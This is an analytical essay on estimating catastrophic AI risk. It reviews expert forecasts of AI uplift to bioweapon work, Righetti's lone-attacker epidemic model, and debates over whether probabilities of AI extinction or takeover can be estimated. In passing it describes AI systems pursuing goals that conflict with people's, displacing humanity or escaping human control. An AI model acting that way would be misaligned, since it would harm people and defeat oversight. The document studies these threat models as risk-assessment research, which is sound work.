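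The Active Site trial was a rare chance to compare forecasts with experimental results. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the trial's results before anyone outside it knew them (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*). The median forecaster expected 12% of novices to complete the three core tasks with the internet alone and 27% to do so with AI. In the trial, 6.6% completed them with the internet alone and 5.2% with AI.

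Virologists were the least accurate, with median predictions of 30% and 40%, while superforecasters predicted 8% and 16%. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, but they suggest that knowing how to do laboratory work doesn't necessarily help someone predict how well beginners will do it.

The same people had estimated the chance that humans would cause a large outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Among the 65 who answered again after seeing the results, the median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. In this group, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 did not change them and nine raised them.

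A cut of one-third, even after such a large surprise, fits what the forecasters believed about the trial. When asked to imagine a future trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, they raised their median from 0.3% to 0.7%. So in their view, a fivefold increase in laboratory success would only roughly double the danger, because an attacker would still need a motive, materials and luck. A disappointing result should lower their estimates by a similarly modest amount.

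The forecasters also expected models to improve, though slowly. Their median prediction for the AI group was 7% if the trial were repeated in 2026 and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. They had underestimated models on benchmarks and overestimated them in the laboratory, so they may have overcorrected in either direction.

The first answers in this survey were lower than the forecasts collected by Williams and colleagues implied. Respondents in that earlier study expected the risk to rise from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI passed a virology test, and o3 had already passed it when Parry and colleagues began. Parry and colleagues also defined an outbreak slightly more broadly, as one causing either 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Yet their median was still 0.3%. The two groups of respondents were different, which could explain part of the gap, but the result is a reason not to treat such conditional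 forecasts as a formula.

The forecasts also varied widely around the median. In the first round, a quarter of the forecasters gave 0.005% or less and a quarter gave 1% or more, which is at least 200 times higher. A government that accepted the low estimates would hardly need to plan for such an outbreak, while a government that accepted the high ones would expect an outbreak at least every century or so. After the forecasters saw the trial's results and one another's answers, their estimates moved much closer together.

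### Righetti's model of a lone attacker

A model cannot remove this disagreement, but it can help to locate it. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, considers one narrow danger, in which one to five people with no state or terrorist organisation behind them make a virus and cause an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths. The model multiplies six quantities:

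Expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

*A* is the number of people with enough education and money to attempt the work. *L* is the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, and *O* is the share of those who could also do it in the real world, where suppliers and the police might stop them. *R* is the share who would try in a given year, *E* is the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic, and *D* is the number of deaths if it does.

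Righetti estimates the first four separately for three groups of people. An arrow in the table shows how an estimate changes if AI acts as a good laboratory coach and planner.

| Quantity | Laboratory biologists with a PhD | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A*: people with the means | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| *L*: could make a virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
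| *O*: could manage it in practice | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| *R*: would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| *E*: attack becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| *D*: deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

Righetti's tables label the third row as the share of people who would be stopped, but the model defines it as a success rate.

For the biologists today, the yearly chance of an epidemic is:

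150,000 × 0.20 × 0.67 × (0.3 ÷ 1,000,000) × 0.20 ≈ 0.12%

The same calculation gives about 0.03% for graduates and 0.01% for everyone else, so the total is about 0.16%. Righetti reports 0.15%, from 100,000 simulations that allow for uncertainty in each quantity. With the AI coach, the three parts become about 0.24%, 0.69% and 0.21%, which add up to 1.1%. This is close to Righetti's figure of 1.05%, which the summary rounds to 1.0%.

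In today's world, about three-quarters of the danger comes from the small group of trained biologists, but in the AI scenario about 60% comes from graduates, because they far outnumber the biologists.

Nearly half of the increase comes from Righetti's assumption that twice as many graduates and other people would try if AI made success more likely. If *R* stayed the same, the total would rise only to about 0.7%. The doubling is reasonable, since people are more likely to attempt things they might achieve, but little evidence supports its size. Righetti rates the evidence on *R* as weak and notes that experts disagree about it.

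Righetti estimates from terrorist case studies and surveys that, of the would-be attackers willing to spend a month on such a project, about 32% would continue for three months and 8% for a year. An AI coach would therefore not raise the overall success rate much unless it helped people who would otherwise give up within a few months.

The AI scenario also assumes an ability that no trial had demonstrated by early December 2026. Righetti's threshold is an experiment showing that AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make an influenza virus within three months. In the closest comparison, the Active Site trial, the confidence interval excludes a 10-point gain on the three core tasks with mid-2025 models. The trial doesn't rule out such a gain with later models, or for graduates, who know more science than most of the novices in the trial.

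### Why the headline figures do not multiply

Righetti reports that expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Multiplying the chance of an epidemic by 2.5 million deaths gives larger numbers:

0.15% × 2,500,000 = 3,750

1.05% × 2,500,000 = 26,250

The mismatch arises because the calculation mixes an average with a median. Righetti gives the death toll a range of 100,000 to 10 million and a lognormal distribution. The median is then 1 million, but a long tail of very large epidemics raises the average to about 2.7 million, close to Righetti's 2.5 million. The figure of 2,000 deaths a year is the median result of the simulations. Multiplying the median toll by 0.15% gives 1,500, and by 1.05% gives 10,500. Both are much closer to the reported results, and rounding and the uneven spread of the other quantities can account for the remaining differences.

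This matters because expected loss is an average. A lottery in which most tickets win nothing has a median prize of zero, but it can still pay out a lot of money. If the simulated deaths roughly follow a lognormal distribution, their average is about four times their median. The expected loss would then be about 8,000 deaths a year today and 58,000 with the AI coach. Righetti's estimate that the extra 12,000 deaths would cost about $100 billion a year, at $8.75 million per life, would also be too low by a factor of about four.

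The uncertainty is larger than this correction. Righetti's 90% interval for the yearly chance of an epidemic runs from 0.02% to 1.4% today, and from 0.15% to 12.75% in the AI scenario. For deaths, the intervals are 146 to 35,000 today and 1,200 to 305,000 in the AI scenario. Because the ranges overlap, someone near the top of today's range would put the current risk higher than someone near the bottom of the AI range would put the risk with AI.

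Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. In the AI scenario, their median estimate of the annual chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, and their median estimate of deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000, with an interval of 550 to 250,000. They differed from Righetti mainly over how many people AI would enable to make a virus. The median expert thought the number of people able to make one would rise from 75,000 to 350,000, while Righetti estimated a rise from 89,000 to 981,000.

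The reviewers' broad agreement is a useful check for mistakes, but it is weaker support than it may seem because their estimates were not independent of Righetti's. They had read a draft with his reasoning and estimates before giving their own. Righetti had also drawn on the survey by Williams and colleagues, which he co-authored, and the Forecasting Research Institute chose the superforecasters partly because they had given good answers in that survey.

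Righetti also considers what would happen if AI helped attackers find a more dangerous virus. The yearly chance of an epidemic would rise only a little further, to 1.3%, but the median number of deaths would reach 52,000 a year because each epidemic would be much worse. These figures do not account for safeguards, states, larger terrorist groups or laboratory accidents. Righetti therefore regards them as closer to a lower limit on the total biological danger from AI systems with these abilities.

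### The numbers on a common scale

Righetti's model can be used to test how much of the gap between the Delphi panel and other forecasters comes from different definitions. About half of the epidemics in the model would kill more than 1 million people, the Delphi threshold. The chance of at least one such epidemic in five years is therefore about 2.6% in the AI scenario and about 0.4% with today's estimates.

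The Delphi panel gave a 21% chance of catastrophic harm from weapons and cyberattacks over a similar period. Someone who accepted all of Righetti's assumptions about AI would still have to attribute more than 18 of those percentage points to attacks by states and organised groups, other weapons, or cyberattacks that cost more than $100 billion. Cyberattacks on that scale are plausible, since NotPetya caused about a tenth of that loss without AI. But if cyberattacks account for most of the 21%, the figure is largely a forecast of financial damage and much weaker evidence about the chance of mass deaths.

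The tournament's threshold is much higher, at 800 million deaths. An epidemic that large would be 80 times as deadly as the upper end of Righetti's main range, so the model would almost never produce one. A superforecaster who gave 0.01% for an AI catastrophe by 2030 and a Delphi expert who gave 21% could therefore both accept Righetti's estimates without contradicting themselves.

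## Whether such probabilities can be estimated at all

Different definitions explain much of the gap between forecasts of AI catastrophe, but even people answering the same question can give estimates that differ a hundredfold. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), there is no standard way to calculate even the most widely discussed figure, the chance that AI destroys humanity's future. Some critics conclude that governments should ignore such numbers.

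Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), both computer scientists, make this argument in detail in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a government that restricts people has to be able to explain why, though they do not object to forecasting as research or to companies using it. A ban on freely downloadable AI models, for example, would harm many companies and researchers, and a probability that nobody could justify would be a poor reason to give them.

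### Past cases, theory and guesswork

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only on the basis of past cases, theory or personal judgement.

A car insurer estimates the probability of an accident from past accidents among similar drivers. Such a set of past events is called a reference class. Choosing one always takes some judgement, but for car accidents the estimates might vary by only about 20%, which is good enough for an insurer. The choice is harder for political events. In 2015, a forecaster could have compared a Greek exit from the euro with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes of currency. For extinction caused by AI, people have proposed reference classes such as the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think that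 none of these helps to estimate how likely anyone is to build an AI system far beyond human abilities, or to lose control of it.

Theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can use them to estimate how often large ones happen. Physics and data from nuclear tests indicate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. No comparable theory covers AI, because the outcome depends on future inventions and on how people govern them. Some researchers have estimated how much computing a human-level system would need by assuming it would need as much as a brain does. Even a correct estimate would not show whether people could control the system.

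That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as guessing. Participants in the 2022 tournament supported their estimates with speculation instead of quantitative models. One idea was that an AI system might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. Narayanan and Kapoor think the participants had no special evidence that made their hunches more credible than anyone else's.

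### Whether a track record would help

A good track record might justify trusting a forecaster who cannot explain a probability estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor object that skill at predicting elections would not make someone's forecast of an alien landing believable, and that a track record shows little about whether a forecaster overestimates the probability of rare dangers.

Their thought experiment compares two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. The exact forecaster always reports it. The cautious forecaster never reports less than 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and the two forecasters answer different sets of questions. The aim is to find how many forecasts each would have to make before there was a 95% chance that the exact forecaster had the better score.

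The answer is about a hundred million under the logarithmic score, which uses the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. It is about a trillion under the Brier score, which uses the squared difference between forecast and outcome.

The numbers are so large because the forecasters differ on only 1% of questions, and then by less than one percentage point. If ε is the cautious forecaster's minimum, here 0.01, the average gap between their logarithmic scores is roughly proportional to ε². After *N* forecasts, luck makes the average scores vary by about √(0.1 ÷ *N*). For the gap to stand out from the luck, *N* has to be on the order of:

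1 ÷ ε⁴ = 1 ÷ 0.01⁴ = 100,000,000

Much of this difficulty comes from giving the forecasters different questions. If both answered the same questions, their scores would be identical on 99% of them, most of the luck would cancel out, and about 100,000 questions would be enough. Only about 1,000 of those would be about events with a probability below 1%, so a test of only rare events could be far shorter.

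Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call the exaggeration of small probabilities "simply empirically undetectable". If 300 unrelated events each have a 1% chance of happening, about three should happen, and the chance that none does is only 5%. If none did, that would be evidence that the 1% estimates were too high. But nobody can assemble 300 unrelated AI catastrophes to forecast, so a test would have to use other rare events, such as coups or bank failures, and success with those might not carry over to AI.

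### Reasons to expect inflated numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect the published estimates are too high. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and people who think it is that powerful may reasonably fear it too. Among people who work on AI safety, a high estimate can also signal commitment to the cause. Many forecasters also belong to communities that already worry about AI.

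Scoring rules may also push estimates upward. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty is infinite for giving zero probability to something that then happens, but very small for exaggerating a rare danger. Anyone with only a vague range in mind therefore has a reason to report the higher end. Forecasters who start from the tournament's published medians and make small adjustments may also converge without any new evidence.

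Agreement between estimates can be misleading. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered a question from a survey of AI researchers. The researchers' answers had ranged from 0% to 100%. The models' median was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of their answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. Models learn from overlapping collections of text, which include much discussion of these estimates, so their answers may be far from independent.

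Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that forecasters might also have reasons to underestimate the danger, but they set these aside because they think the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict others' freedom. That principle is politically reasonable, but it does not show that the true probability is low. A reader's comment under their essay points out that uncertainty applies to both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor also assert that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and they have no reference class for that either.

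### Replies from a lawyer and from forecasters

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), the law professor Matthew Tokson answers that the parts of an extinction scenario have precedents. He divides the scenario into three steps: people build a system more capable than themselves, it pursues goals that conflict with theirs, and it displaces them. The precedents for the first step include chess and Go, where machines already outperform people. Those for the second include a system that was supposed to sort data quickly and deleted it instead. Those for the third are the many species that humans and invasive animals have wiped out. A forecaster can then estimate the probability of each step and multiply the estimates.

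These precedents show that each step is conceivable, but most do not show how often such a step occurs. Success at chess, for example, does not show how likely a machine is to surpass people at everything. Multiplying the three estimates also compounds their errors. If each could be three times too high or too low, the product could be 27 times too high or too low.

Tokson's other, stronger reply is that governments have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without precise probabilities. If they could never act on a belief that reasonable people reject, many existing laws would have to be repealed. Tokson accepts that AI is more uncertain than these subjects, and that a particular regulation might still do more harm than good. For nontrivial risks of catastrophe, Tokson recommends maximin, the rule of choosing the policy with the least bad worst case.

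*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) gives the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. The engineers had no large statistical trials, but NASA still had to decide whether to launch. Imprecise and disputed probabilities are normal in such decisions, and waiting is also a choice. The comparison with AI is imperfect, though, because the engineers had seen damaged seals on earlier flights.

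Forecasters also argue that a stated number can be checked and disputed. "Negligible" might mean one in a thousand to one person and one in a billion to another. If someone says "one in a million", others can ask what would raise that figure to one in a thousand, and two people who disagree about the total may find they agree about the warning signs. Numbers also show how opinion changes. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the community's probability that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% in late January 2022 and 70% on 11 February, before the invasion began on 24 February.

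However, that forecast could be checked within weeks, unlike a forecast about the year 2100. People can also misunderstand numbers. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that label only for a figure about a thousand times lower. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) recommends comparing a subjective probability with that of a familiar event. For example, a 3% chance is about the chance of rolling two sixes with two dice.

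### An attempt to find reference classes

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, the researcher Zach Freitas-Groff tries to supply the comparisons that Narayanan and Kapoor say are missing. Freitas-Groff compares AI systems that surpass humans at most things to several precedents, including the arrival of intelligent species, earlier inventions that people feared, defective products and AI incidents so far. Depending on the comparison, the starting estimate for human extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

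In the species comparison, this range comes from the choice of which species to count, since the fossil record is the same each time. About half of all large animal species died out shortly after humans reached them. If humans are the only relevant example of a highly intelligent newcomer, the estimate is 50%. If all eight species of great ape count, and the other seven caused no extinctions, the average falls to 6.25%. If all 450 or so primate species count, it falls to 0.11%.

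The comparison with inventions has a similar weakness. No invention has caused human extinction, so the estimate depends on a formula that allows for an event that has never happened. With the version that Freitas-Groff uses, the estimated chance after *n* harmless inventions is:

0.5 ÷ (*n* + 1)

Ten feared inventions would give a probability of about 4.5%, and a hundred would give about 0.5%. The result therefore depends on how many inventions someone considers threatening enough to count.

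Freitas-Groff calls the work rough and presents it as the start of a discussion. The work makes disagreements easier to locate, because anyone who gives a very high or very low probability can be asked which comparison supports it. But it largely confirms that the choice of comparison determines the estimate of extinction risk.

### Harms that have a history

The lack of past cases is a smaller problem for disasters that people survive. Since 1918, four pandemics of influenza or coronavirus have each killed about a million people or more, an average of one every 27 years. This record is some evidence for a yearly chance of about 4% of another pandemic of that size, whatever its cause. Cyberattacks and financial crashes are even more common.

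Researchers can estimate the chance of a large cyberattack a little as they do for asteroid impacts, from how often smaller ones happen. In the past decade or so, one attack, NotPetya, caused a loss of about $10 billion. If attacks ten times as costly are five to 20 times as rare, a $100 billion attack should happen about once every 50 to 200 years, a yearly chance of between 0.5% and 2%. The higher figure is four times the lower, while the highest of Freitas-Groff's estimates for extinction is more than 1,600 times the lowest.

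This calculation is only a rough guide because it starts from a single event. It also assumes that the future will resemble the past. That assumption is more reasonable for asteroids than for cyberattacks, because hackers changed their behaviour when they acquired AI agents in 2026, and defenders are changing theirs too.

Most of the history also comes from a time when AI played no part. To estimate what AI contributes, a forecaster needs two numbers, the chance of the disaster without AI and the factor by which AI multiplies it:

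AI's contribution = chance without AI × (multiplier − 1)

If the yearly chance of a $100 billion cyberattack were 1% without AI, AI would add one percentage point if it doubled that chance and four if it multiplied it by five. Nobody knows how much AI multiplies the chance, but experiments and incident records can gradually narrow the range of estimates.

A deliberate pandemic is harder to estimate because the chance without AI is also unknown. Nobody has ever killed a million people by releasing a virus, so the 0.3% a year that experts gave for a smaller human-caused epidemic was itself a judgement. The formula doesn't help with a swarm of AI agents that escapes human control, because the chance of that without AI is zero.

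Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore weaker for more familiar harms. It applies almost fully to a loss of control, partly to engineered pandemics and least to cyberattacks and crashes. Its strength also depends on how severe the harm is. They dismiss the tournament's forecasts of catastrophe as well as those of extinction, with some justification, because even the influenza of 1918 killed well under the 10% of humanity that the tournament counted as a catastrophe. They are more favourable to forecasts of AI's economic effects and accept weaker evidence for modest measures such as preparing for economic disruption.

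Even familiar harms remain difficult to estimate because, as another reader commented under their essay, the chance of an AI disaster depends on what people do to prevent it. Astronomers can calculate the chance that an asteroid will hit, assuming nobody tries to deflect it. With AI, "no precautions" is hard to define, because companies make their systems more controllable partly to sell them. The Delphi study's two sets of forecasts, with and without new safeguards, only partly solve this problem.

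### When the argument for safety may be wrong

Some experts do feel able to calculate the chance of a disaster, and find that it is extremely small. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show why such a result can reassure people too much. A safety report gives the probability of disaster only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Let *X* be the disaster and *A* the event that the argument is sound. The full probability is then:

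P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose that a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader gives it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw. Even if it does, the reader thinks disaster unlikely, and gives that a 1 in 1,000 chance too. The calculation is:

P(*X*) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

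The answer is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. The correction matters only when the original estimate is very low, as the same assumptions show for other starting figures:

| Probability in the report | Probability after allowing for error |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1 billion | About 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | About 2 in 1 million |
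| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | 9.99% |

If anything, 1 in 1,000 is too low an estimate of the chance of a serious flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The flaw may be in the calculation, the model or the underlying theory. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out reactions involving one form of lithium. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, without knowing that radioactivity heats it.

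### Particle colliders and the burning atmosphere

Physicists faced this problem before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened in New York State in 2000. Some people feared that it might produce a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert the whole Earth into a different kind of matter. Physicists replied that cosmic rays cause similar collisions in space all the time, and that the Moon and stars have survived. From this, one group calculated that the chance of disaster was below 2 in 100 million over the collider's planned ten years.

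Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found serious mistakes in how physicists interpreted their limits on the risk that a collider would destroy the Earth. One group, whose limit was 2 in 100 million for a ten-year run, wrote that the collider could safely run for 500 million years. But over 50 million such runs, a risk at that limit would add up to one expected catastrophe, so the limit was compatible with a high chance of destroying the Earth at some point. A second group had described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", but withdrew the reassurance after Kent objected.

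The calculation also had a subtler flaw. People can observe only a world that has survived, so the survival of their own planet is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The collider had been running for five years before two researchers pointed this out and corrected the argument. Their new limit was much lower, at one in a trillion per year. A flaw in a safety argument means only that the argument has not ruled out the danger.

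The physicists who assessed the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva for a similar danger, tiny black holes, gave three arguments. Theory implies that such black holes would evaporate at once. If they did not, they would probably keep their electric charge, and the ones that cosmic rays create would already have done visible damage. If that reasoning also failed, the survival of very dense stars would still show that any black hole would grow too slowly to matter. Ord and colleagues praise this method because each argument covers the case in which the previous one is wrong, but they did not think the physicists' report settled the question. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the whole argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and nobody had shown that it was.

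One of those physicists, Michelangelo Mangano, spoke in a talk of odds below 1 in 10⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). The physics may imply odds that low, but nobody should be that confident, because no human argument is that reliable.

The fear that an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere led to a quoted probability that may never have been calculated. In 1959, the writer Pearl Buck reported a conversation with Arthur Compton, a leader of the wartime bomb project. According to Buck, Compton said he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Kent could find no calculation that would produce such a figure, and the physicist Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work, thought Compton had made it up.

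Bethe thought that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible", according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. That makes P(*X* | *A*) zero in the formula, but the argument could still be wrong. The scientists who wrote up the calculations in 1946 recognised this and called for further work because their argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis. Later calculations with very pessimistic assumptions reached the same conclusion, which makes an error less likely.

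Arguments that AI is safe are much less mature than nuclear physics. Suppose a company calculates a 1 in 10 million yearly chance that its model will help someone kill a million people. If the argument behind that figure has a 1% chance of being unsound, and the yearly chance of such an attack would be 1 in 1,000 if it were, the overall probability is about 1 in 100,000, a hundred times the company's figure.

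The same formula lowers extremely high estimates. If someone argues that catastrophe is 99.9% certain, almost any mistake in the argument would mean the estimate should be lower. The formula therefore counts against near-certainty that catastrophe will happen or that it won't, and it doesn't support estimates in the middle, such as 10%.

Narayanan and Kapoor cite the possibility of such errors as an argument against forecasters. No model can calculate the chance that it is wrong, so anyone who allows for that chance has to guess. Ord and colleagues agree that the chance of disaster if a model is flawed is especially hard to estimate. But leaving that chance out amounts to guessing that it is zero, which is usually a worse guess than an explicit estimate.

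### Averaging over what nobody knows

It is tempting to treat an unknown probability as a negligible one. Suppose that someone finds two estimates of a yearly risk equally believable, 1% and 0.001%. The average is:

0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 0.001% ≈ 0.5%

The higher estimate largely determines the confidence-weighted average. Even a person who was 99% confident in the lower estimate would have an average of about 0.011%, eleven times that estimate. A person can therefore treat the risk as negligible only if they are almost sure that the higher estimate is wrong.

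Averaging probabilities is uncontroversial when the weights are known. If a coin toss decides between a jar with 1 red ball in 100 and a jar with 1 in 100,000, the chance of drawing a red ball is about 0.5%. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* treats uncertainty about which model is right in the same way, as part of a single probability. But for AI, the two estimates and the equal weights are themselves judgements, and the average is no better founded than they are.

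A draft essay, *The humble cosmologist's P(doom) paradox*, takes this objection to an extreme. A journalist asks a cosmologist for the chance that the universe is a simulation and that its makers will turn it off. The cosmologist has no idea, but agrees to spread the probability evenly over 100 ranges, giving a 1% chance that the true figure lies between 10% and 100%, a 1% chance that it lies between 1% and 10%, and so on down to 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. The average is 1 in 230, and the journalist prints it as a prediction.

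A comment under the essay shows that this number depends almost entirely on the lowest probability the cosmologist included. If that probability is *a*, the average is about 1 ÷ ln(1 ÷ *a*), where ln is the natural logarithm. A lower limit of 1 in 10¹⁰ would have given about 1 in 23, and a limit of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ about 1 in 2,300. The cosmologist had no reason to prefer any of these limits.

The type of average matters too. The geometric mean of 1% and 0.001% (the square root of their product) is about 0.03%, roughly one-sixteenth of the ordinary average. For the 50-year risk of extinction, Freitas-Groff got an ordinary average of 3.75% and a geometric mean of 0.03% from the same comparisons. The ordinary average is the right one if each figure describes a way the world might be, as with the jars. The choice is less clear if the figures are several people's opinions. Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak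 (2014), in *Groupthink*, prove that requirements for merging opinions can contradict each other even when each seems reasonable.

An average can also hide how the risk is distributed. *'Dissolving' AI Risk* uses a survey in which 42 people estimated the probability of each step by which an uncontrolled AI system might permanently disempower humanity. Multiplying their average estimates gives 18.7%. The essay's own method, which accounts for the uncertainty in each step, gives 1.6% and suggests that the true risk is more likely than not to be below 3%. One very unlikely step makes the whole sequence unlikely, so most combinations of plausible estimates produce a low risk, while a few produce a very high one. On this view, it is more useful to find out whether the actual world is a low-risk or a high-risk one than to refine the average.

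Some philosophers would refuse to average at all. DiGiovanni (2025) argues in *Should you go with your best guess?* that a person with conflicting evidence may have no good reason to settle on one number, and can represent the belief as a range instead. DiGiovanni admits that the ends of the range are also arbitrary, but the range at least does not hide the lack of evidence.

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, argues that perfectly rational people would always assign a single probability to an event. He considers two bets on the same event. One pays $15 if the event happens and costs $10 if it does not, and the other does the reverse. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5. A person who will say only that the probability is between 10% and 80% might turn down each bet when it is offered and miss the certain $5. However, someone who knows that both bets are coming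 can accept them without any opinion about how likely the event is.

How much this dispute matters depends on the decision. The $10 million safeguard against a $100 billion loss, discussed earlier, breaks even at a probability of 0.01%, and the $50 billion restriction breaks even at 50%. Someone unsure whether the probability is 0.001% or 1% would have to decide how to weight the two estimates before buying the safeguard, though a weight of just 1% on the higher estimate would justify it. No weighting would justify the restriction, because the average could not exceed 1%.

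## The argument from a non-zero probability

Someone who trusts none of the published estimates can still argue that AI catastrophe deserves concern, because nobody has shown that its probability is zero. Bengio's *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024) makes one of the fullest cases for acting without a reliable probability estimate. It is mostly about AI systems that surpass people and escape their control, but it also covers deliberate misuse, such as a biological attack or the destruction of a democracy.

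Bengio answers one objection after another instead of setting out a formal argument. Arranged as premises, the case runs like this:

1. AI could cause a catastrophe. Nobody knows how to make sure that a system more capable than people will behave as intended, and people could abuse even a system that obeys them.
2. The harm would be very great.
3. Nobody knows how soon it might happen, and laws, regulators and treaties take years to set up.
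4. With so much at stake, anyone who says there is nothing to worry about needs very strong evidence, and nobody has provided it.
5. Concern is therefore justified now.

The point about timing is aimed at people who would rather wait for clearer signs of danger. *Response to Oren Etzioni*, a 2020 online commentary on a sceptic's article, compares waiting to refusing to fund a disease-control agency until a local outbreak has begun to spread.

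There is more disagreement about who bears the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor put it on people who want to restrict others' freedom, while Bengio puts it on people who want to dismiss the danger. Someone can accept both rules for different decisions. A government could fund research into a danger that nobody has ruled out, and still refuse to ban anything until someone has shown that the ban is necessary. But the rules conflict over regulation and treaties, which Bengio also wants.

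### How likely the harm has to be

Even if all four premises are true, they establish only that a catastrophe could happen. To reach the conclusion, someone has to add how likely it must be, and there are three ways to do so:

- Any probability above zero is enough.
- The probability has to be large enough to take seriously, perhaps one in a thousand but not one in a trillion.
- People have to weigh the probability and the size of the harm against what a precaution costs and how well it works.

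Bengio sometimes seems to require only a very low probability, arguing in the essay that, with stakes this high, even an unlikely catastrophe "should rationally demand our attention". That doesn't mean any non-zero probability is enough. Bengio also writes that the worst risks need attention "if only to make sure that their probability is infinitesimal", which implies that people could stop worrying about a risk once they knew its probability was that small.

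In the essay, Bengio tells people who want to speed up AI that a rational decision has to count both the pros and the cons, and that it may be worth finding a cure for cancer a bit later to control the risks first. He therefore holds that a non-negligible probability justifies attention and research, and that the benefits of larger measures have to outweigh their downsides. He goes further when he claims that decision theory "leads to the precautionary principle", but weighing probabilities against downsides doesn't always favour precaution.

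Other people have used the strongest version of the argument. The journalist Dylan Matthews attended a 2015 effective altruism conference where people argued that reducing AI risk was enormously important even if the chance of success was arbitrarily small. *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* (2015) defends work on AI safety but accepts that Matthews heard this argument, and a reader who also attended reported hearing it.

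### Why "above zero" justifies too much

An alien invasion is possible and would be very bad. Nobody knows when one might come, defences would take decades to build, and nobody can prove that no fleet is on its way. If any probability above zero is reason enough for concern, governments should be concerned about aliens now, and equally concerned about every other disaster that anyone can describe without contradiction.

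More evidence would not shorten the list of dangers with a non-zero probability. Any argument that a danger is impossible might contain a mistake, as Ord and colleagues pointed out, so an honest estimate of its probability is never quite zero. Sceptics therefore cannot win the debate if they have to prove that the probability is zero.

Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who doubts that AI is an existential threat, wrote in *MIT Technology Review* in 2020 that some theorists want people to plan for very unlikely disasters as though they were inevitable. He called this "a silly argument: it can be used to justify just about anything".

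Etzioni compared this argument to Pascal's wager. The seventeenth-century philosopher Blaise Pascal argued that people should live as if the Christian God exists, because those who wrongly bet against God face an eternity in hell. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so the argument applies however unlikely God is. Etzioni replied by imagining an anti-Christian God who punishes every Christian act with everlasting hell. This God is very unlikely too, but by the same reasoning, people should avoid Christian acts.

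A new AI model might help someone cause a pandemic, and might also help scientists find a vaccine that stops one. Both probabilities are above zero, so the strongest version of the argument gives reason for concern both about building the model and about not building it. Deciding whether to build it requires estimating which outcome is more likely and by how much.

Etzioni preferred to look for early warning signs, which he compared to canaries in a coal mine. One was a voice assistant that could hold a substantive conversation on a rich topic. Chatbots can now do this, which gives anyone who shared Etzioni's view in 2020 a reason to raise their estimate of the danger. It doesn't affect the argument that any probability above zero is reason enough to act, since that argument doesn't depend on how high the probability is.

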